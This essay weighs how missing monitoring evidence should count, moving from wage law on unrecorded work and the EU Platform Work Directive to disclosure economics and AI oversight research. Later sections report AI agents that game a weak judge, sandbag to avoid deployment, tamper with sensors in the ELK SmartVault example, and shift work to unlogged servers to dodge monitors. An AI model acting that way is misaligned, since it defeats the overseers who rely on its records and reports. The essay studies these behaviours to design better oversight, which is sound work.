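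Monitoring software could also weaken the defence. If a dashboard shows that somebody was typing at ten o'clock every night, their employer has some reason to suspect unpaid work. That would not help the counsellor, whose unrecorded conversations produce no such warning. The employer may have no way to learn of work in a coverage gap unless the worker reports it.

### Minutes too small to count

Federal law also lets employers ignore some work that everyone agrees took place. In Mt. Clemens, the Supreme Court said that when a dispute concerns only a few seconds or minutes beyond scheduled hours, "such trifles may be disregarded". This is called the de minimis rule, and it amounts to zero-scoring. The court disregards the time because it is too small to be worth recording and paying for, not because it infers, as an activity score does, that the worker was idle.

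The de minimis rule sets no fixed number of minutes. The jury in the Tyson case found that the time spent on gear was more than de minimis. Frequency matters too, because ten minutes a day comes to 40 hours, a full week's work, over 240 working days. The Justice Department's brief in the East Penn case quotes a 2023 ruling by the Second Circuit that even "a handful of minutes on most days" adds up to thousands of minutes over several years.

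In its 2024 opinion on the Connexx call center, the Ninth Circuit kept the de minimis rule for federal claims but would not dismiss the workers' case under it. Courts in that circuit consider how hard it would be to record the extra time, how much there is in total and how regularly the work occurs. Starting a computer before every shift is regular work, and Connexx's badge readers could have helped to record it.

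California is stricter than federal law. In Troester v. Starbucks (2018), a shift supervisor clocked out each night before sending sales data to headquarters, setting the alarm and locking the door. These tasks took four to ten minutes and added up to 12 hours and 50 minutes over 17 months, worth $102.67 at the minimum wage. The California Supreme Court held that the state's wage laws had not adopted the federal rule that lets employers disregard brief, hard-to-record work, and that Starbucks could not regularly require several minutes of unpaid work. It did not decide whether some work might be so brief or irregular that recording it would be unreasonable. The court also noted that technology had made small amounts of time easier to track.

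When Mt. Clemens was decided, 200 people lined up at a mechanical clock, and recording each person's extra minutes would have taken a lot of clerical work. An employer whose software labels every second active or idle will find it much harder to argue that five minutes are too difficult to record. The argument would be stronger for brief, irregular work away from the computer, such as a counsellor's half-minute reply to a client in the car park, because filling in a form could take longer than the reply.

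## Whether silence should count against the party being judged

Under the Mt. Clemens rule, a gap in the time records counts against the employer, who had a duty to keep them. Economists have a serious argument for the opposite rule, in which a judge who gets no evidence of good work assumes there was none. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. In one model in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman can withhold information about a product, and buyers expect anything withheld to be unfavourable.

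### Why silence can reveal the worst

The argument needs five premises:

1. The party being judged knows how good its work was.
2. It can prove this at no cost.
3. It cannot forge the proof.
4. It wants the best score it can get.
5. The judge knows all this, and gives a silent party the average value of everyone who stays silent.

Suppose 300 agents fix bugs, and the test server gives each agent a signed report of the tests that agent ran. A hundred agents ran all the tests (worth 100 points), a hundred ran half (50 points), and a hundred ran none (0 points). Each agent can attach its report or leave it out, and the judge has no other access to the server.

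| Agents that attach a report | Average value of the silent agents | Agents that would now gain by attaching one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Those that ran all the tests |
| Those that ran all the tests | 25 | Those that ran half |
| Those that ran all or half | 0 | None |

If everyone stays silent, the best agents get 50 points for work worth 100, so they attach their reports. That lowers the average of the remaining agents, which gives the middle group a reason to attach theirs too. Only the agents that ran no tests still stay silent, so a score of zero for silence is correct. With more levels of quality there are more steps, but the best of the silent agents always have a reason to attach their reports.

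This is a better argument for zero-scoring than any in the software described so far, because it explains why a blank is informative. In the formula for interpreting a blank, the agents' wish for a good score raises the detection probability to one. Employers reason the same way when they refuse to refund a taxi fare without a receipt. Nearly every passenger can get a free receipt, so a missing one is suspicious.

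### Where the premises fail

Some parties have nothing they could show. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that if a judge can't tell whether a silent party has no evidence or is withholding it, parties with bad news can hide among those with no evidence. Suppose that the server fails to issue a report to a share $h$ of the agents, regardless of what they did. The other agents that ran all or half of the tests still attach theirs. The silent group then contains $100h$ agents worth 100 points, $100h$ worth 50 and 100 worth nothing, so its average value is

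$$\frac{100h \times 100 + 100h \times 50}{100 + 200h} = \frac{150h}{1 + 2h}.$$

| Share of agents that cannot get a report | Average value of silent agents | Silent agents that ran at least half the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 of 100 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 20 of 120 |
| 40% | 33.3 | 80 of 180 |
| 100% | 50 | 200 of 300 |

Scoring silence as zero is right only in the first row. In the last row, a coverage gap, the judge learns nothing from silence, and the average is the same as it was before anyone looked. In the rows between, no single score is fair. At 40%, for example, a score of 33 is too generous to the 100 agents that ran no tests and too harsh on the other 80.

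The judge could do better by finding out which agents could get a report. If the server keeps a list of the reports it issued, the judge can give zero to the silent agents on the list and treat the other silent agents as unknown. A keyboard monitor has no such list. The counsellor's case is also close to the last row of the table, because a client's signature can prove that a session took place, but the counsellor has no free and reliable way to prove having listened well.

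Providing proof can also take effort. Suppose that every agent can get a report, but attaching it takes effort equivalent to losing 30 points. The agents that ran all the tests still attach theirs, because 70 is more than 50. If the judge then values silence at 25, the middle group attaches no report, since attaching one would leave it with only 20. Half of the silent agents did useful work, so it would be a mistake to give every silent agent a zero.

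But if the judge announces in advance that silence will score zero, the middle group attaches its reports after all, because 20 points is better than none. Only the agents that ran no tests stay silent, so the zero is correct. Announcing the rule made it accurate, but each member of the middle group gives up 30 points to provide proof and ends up 5 points worse off than under the more generous judge. A judge who defends such a rule as accurate should also count the points given up to provide proof.

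People often have to give up time or privacy to prove what they did. The counsellor could record every session, but much of the loss of privacy would fall on clients, who have no stake in the counsellor's score. A client who knew about the recording might also say less, which would make the counselling worse.

The last premise requires judges to read silence correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

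Among the 300 agents with free reports, a judge would make that error by stopping at the first row of the table and still giving 50 points to agents that stay silent. Agents that ran no tests would gain 50 points they had not earned, and agents that ran half the tests would have no reason to attach a report.

The experiment partly supports zero-scoring, because it suggests people left to their own judgement give silence too much credit. It is weaker evidence about coverage gaps, where the party may have nothing to disclose. The finding about feedback is probably more worrying for a monitor's operator. Receivers needed repeated feedback on what silence had meant, and a manager who never finds out what happened in the gap will not get it.

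### What happens if silence costs nothing

A judge who never holds missing evidence against an agent gives it a reason to work where the monitor can't see. Suppose that skipping the tests saves an agent effort worth 5 points and carries a penalty of 100 if caught. If the log covers the tests and catches nine skipped runs in ten, the average penalty for skipping is 90 points. If the agent can send its tests to an unlogged server instead, or merely leave the impression that it did, there is no penalty. An agent that wants to skip the tests will use the server. An agent that doesn't plan to skip them may use it too, if it has learned that work there never leads to a bad score.

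Giving credit for unseen work can tempt a party to move work out of view only if the party can choose where the work happens. The counsellor cannot hold a conversation through the keyboard, so crediting unrecorded sessions doesn't create this temptation. The employee who switches the monitor off before going out does have a choice, and so does an agent with several tools. If an "unknown" verdict has no consequences, they can avoid being judged by working where the monitor cannot see.

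### Asking the party what happened

The easiest way to fill a gap in the record is to ask the party being judged. With manual time, for example, the worker states what the software missed and a manager decides whether to believe it. Asking an AI model is attractive because the model may have information about its own actions that no log contains.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out the main difficulty with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's many locks and traps, in combinations too complicated for people to follow. It chooses its actions as follows:

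1. A prediction model takes the camera's picture so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People look at predicted videos and rate them. A second model learns to predict the ratings.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video should get a high rating.

Some action sequences produce a good video by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake, and people who see only the video would approve them. But to predict that the camera would show a diamond after a theft, the prediction model must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The problem is to train a model to report this latent knowledge.

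The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a part that shares the prediction model's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates what the prediction model has computed about the room into terms that people use. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from only the predicted video and the actions.

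| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber takes the diamond and alters the picture undetectably | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can train the reporter on cases like the first two, where both versions give the same answers and get the same score. The versions give different answers only in the last case, for which nobody can supply a reliable answer. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

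The same-record limit doesn't make the problem impossible to solve. The human simulator is subject to the limit because it bases its answers on what a person could see. The direct translator can also use a second record, the prediction model's own calculations. But a developer who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the reporter is using that record.

Christiano and colleagues considered installing more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other. They think independent sensors are worth having but do not want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might defeat any particular set. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

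The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which followed its call for proposals, discusses the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. This could favor a direct translator over a human simulator, because only the direct translator can give different answers about two situations that look the same on camera. But a reporter could also vary its answers without being honest. It could treat the prediction model's internal state as a random number and use it to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers would then vary as much as the true ones but be unrelated to what actually happened.

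### How far the problem has moved

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess. This is a broader name for the human simulator, since the evaluator may be a machine.

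Two proven results concern agents capable enough to earn the highest possible score. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the training method doesn't favor some agents over others with the same score.

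Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty and always misses one subtle fault, which occurs in 50 of them. An honest agent that notices the fault matches 950 labels, while an agent that predicts the engineer's labels matches all 1,000. If the developer removes those 50 pieces, both agents match the remaining 950 labels, so neither scores higher.

The second result is about what training may produce, so it does not show that dishonesty is likely. It also leaves room for methods that prefer one of two agents with the same score, for example by examining their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using such methods to provide feedback. Their proofs generously assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question has a clear meaning.

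One of their examples shows how a good self-report would handle missing information. A weather agent learns that the wind gauge at its station has jammed and always reads "no wind". If a second station checks its answers, a capable agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is. The second station's check does not depend on the jammed gauge, and the developers of the SmartVault have no such independent check.

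*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews studies that looked for knowledge models hold but do not express. In these studies, signals inside a model predicted whether a claim was true even when the model's text was misleading. The paper proposes training a model under several labeled levels of oversight, then asking it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. The model would still have to extrapolate from the evaluators it met in training to one that nobody could provide.

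Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built a test with known answers by training models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. They then tried many techniques to help an auditor guess the secret, and many worked better than simple baselines. This is encouraging for cases where an auditor suspects that a model is hiding something. But the researchers planted each secret themselves, and a model that acquires one in ordinary training may store or conceal it differently.

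### Rewarding a model for confessing

OpenAI has tried a more direct method, described in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In training, a model does a task and then writes a report, called a confession, in which it lists each objective, assesses whether its answer met it, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the task, so the model can keep what it gained by cheating and earn a second reward for admitting it.

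In the disclosure argument, a party with bad news stays silent because the news would lower its score. Confession training removes that reason for silence. Barak and colleagues expect it to favour honest confessions because they are easier to produce than convincing lies. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while cheating fools the task's judge 50% of the time. Training on the task then favours cheating. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that cheated can show exactly how. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the cheating is rewarded more often than lying about it.

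One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at detecting failures as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Checking an admission about one sentence is much easier than finding the faulty sentence.

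In a later analysis on different kinds of tasks, training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model seldom accused itself wrongly. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to name the behaviour and mark an objective as failed. On one test of deliberately poor performance, the confessions seemed to get worse. The model had a motive to answer badly, because its instructions made good scores a reason not to deploy it. It often admitted that its answers were wrong but not why it had given them. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline, but the motive may be the most important part for a monitor.

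Models were also more likely to give a false confession when they had broken a rule through real confusion, as one would expect, since a model can't report what it hasn't noticed. Barak and colleagues point out that because a model confesses by answering set questions, a confession may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, which the model's written reasoning can reveal. In their first comparison, a second model that monitored for certain influences often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped. The test suited confessions poorly because many of the influences were not misbehaviour.

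Confessions are probably more useful for finding hidden faults than for giving credit for hidden work. If the billing agent admits that it skipped the tests, the judge has good reason to believe it, particularly if the admission carried no penalty. If it reports that it ran them on the other server, a judge without access to that server still cannot tell whether it did, because a dishonest agent could report the same thing. A developer might trust the report more if the agent had confessed truthfully in many cases that somebody could check, but that trust would depend on the kind of generalisation from easy cases to hard ones that Friedl and colleagues warn about.

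The rewards also have to stay separate. If a developer started lowering the task score after every admission, the model would have the same incentive to keep quiet as a worker who expects a reprimand.

### Four rules for an unknown

When neither records nor self-reports settle a case, somebody still has to act. One option is to count missing evidence against whoever controls what the monitor records. At the clinic, the employer chose a sensor that records only typing, so it would pay for a booked session unless it had evidence that the session did not happen. If a worker switched off a monitor they had agreed to keep on, the missing evidence would count against the worker. This rule is appealing because it gives whoever can close the gap a reason to do so. Its weakness is that an employer may close the gap with a microphone, when the client and counsellor might both prefer that the session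 not be recorded.

Another is to audit a random sample. If skipping the tests saves 5 points and an audit catches a skipped run 90% of the time, with a penalty of 100, then skipping stops paying once the chance $a$ of an audit satisfies

$$a \times 0.9 \times 100 > 5, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad a > 5.6\%.$$

In the earlier example, that would mean checking about 11 of the 180 unknown verdicts each day. At five minutes each, the checks would take 55 minutes, compared with 15 hours for all 180. The audit has to use another record, such as the server's files.

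A random sample also shows what usually happens where the monitor can't see. If auditors check 220 of the unknown cases over a month and find that the agent ran the tests in 187, then it ran them in about 85% of all the unknown cases, give or take 5 percentage points. That narrows the bounds on the total, though it doesn't show what happened in any case that nobody audited.

The operator can also send every unknown to a person. This is the best rule for rare, serious decisions such as dismissal, provided the person can look beyond the record and overrule the software. A reviewer who has only the software's data will tend to approve whatever it recommends.

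The remaining rule is to withhold the consequence until evidence arrives. This works well when waiting does little harm and someone is looking for the evidence. But the rule is ambiguous, because the consequence may be a penalty or a permission. While the verdict remains unknown, the rule favours the counsellor, who loses no pay over an unrecorded session, but not the billing agent, which cannot release code whose tests nobody can confirm.

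A clinic could combine these rules by paying for all booked sessions, checking one in twenty against the signatures at reception, and having a manager meet the counsellor before it acts on a discrepancy.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

European law provides for human review of some of these decisions. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated monitoring or decision-making to organise paid work through an app or website. Its rules on such systems protect people whether or not they count as employees, whereas American wage law does not protect freelancers. The directive would not cover a counsellor at an ordinary clinic.

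Article 9 requires platforms to tell people which categories of data and actions the software monitors, the main factors in its decisions and their relative importance, and the grounds on which it can refuse payment or suspend an account. A worker could compare the monitored categories with an ordinary day's work and notice what is missing. The article does not require platforms to list the relevant work their software cannot detect, although that list would be more useful to somebody who has just scored 10%.

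Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful to them. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee the software's decisions. Those staff must have the training and authority to overrule it, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how individual automated decisions affect people, with workers' representatives taking part.

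Article 11 entitles people to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and to a contact person who can discuss the facts behind it. For the most serious decisions, including a refusal to pay for work, the platform must also give written reasons. Article 10 does not list refusal of payment among the decisions that only a human may take, so software might still be able to refuse payment unless the refusal counts as an equivalent detriment. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the rules also let people contest significant decisions and have a human review them.

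A courier whose phone lost its signal during a delivery could use these rights to ask why the platform refused payment, and to offer the customer's message as evidence. Articles 9 and 10 do not settle who should bear the loss if there is no evidence. The directive does put the burden of proof on the platform in a related dispute, over whether a worker is an employee. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the worker, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise.

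The directive also limits how far platforms can fill gaps by collecting more data. Article 7 forbids them to use automated systems to process data about private conversations or a worker's emotional state, or to collect personal data while a person is neither working nor offering to work. The law therefore requires some gaps in a platform's records, and it would be unreasonable to hold those gaps against the worker.

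Most workers cannot yet rely on these rules, which national governments must first write into law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries that had adopted the necessary laws. About half of the other 24 were still debating legislation. The fourth country is probably Lithuania, which appears with those three in the subject tags of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli cite a figure of about 43 million people working through apps in the European Union.

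### Why an AI agent needs different rules

One reason to give a worker the benefit of the doubt is that the worker may be owed money. If the counsellor held the session, the clinic owes wages for it whether or not a sensor recorded it. An agent isn't owed wages, so if a judge wrongly gives it a score of zero, the loss falls mainly on the operator, who may discard good code or train the model to behave worse.

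An agent may also have more control over the record than a worker does. A worker can switch off a monitor or invent hours, but the employer usually decides what the software records. An agent may be able to choose an unlogged tool over a logged one, start a script that runs elsewhere, or write the log itself. A rule that always credited its unseen work would reward it for leaving work out of the record, and training on those scores could produce deceptive inflation.

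A gap in what the monitor can see shouldn't necessarily count against the agent. If the developer put the tests on a server that keeps no log and told the agent to use it, a score of zero teaches the agent only that following instructions is unrewarding. The agent may then run the tests again in the terminal, needlessly, just to create a record for the monitor.

A judge can avoid both mistakes by scoring where the agent chose to work separately from the work it did there. If the agent was told to run the tests in the logged terminal and could have done so, it broke a rule by using the other server, and the judge can mark that as a failure. The judge still doesn't know whether the tests ran. If the tests could only run on that server, the agent broke no rule, and the developer should connect that server's log.

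Audits also affect workers and models differently. A worker who hears that the clinic checks one session in twenty may change their behaviour that day. A penalty changes a model only when a developer uses it in training, so an audit of a deployed agent may catch a fault without deterring the next one. Random audits can work during training because the model learns from average rewards, but at an audit rate of 6% it learns from only about one unlogged run in 17.

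Giving a party the right to contest a decision assumes that it has interests to defend and may offer facts that the judge doesn't have. An agent can write an appeal, but if a successful appeal raised its score, training would favour whatever wording persuaded the reviewer. For this reason, confession training rewards the report separately.

A strict rule for judging an agent makes most sense when the decision is whether to let it act. The minimax policy, which treats anything that can never be observed as the worst case, would be cruel if used to calculate wages, but it is often sensible for deciding whether to release code. Delay does not harm the agent, and an untested billing program could charge thousands of customers the wrong amount. The operator can also run the tests again, whereas a clinic cannot rerun a counselling session. Rerunning the tests would show whether the code passes,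 but not whether the agent had ever checked it.
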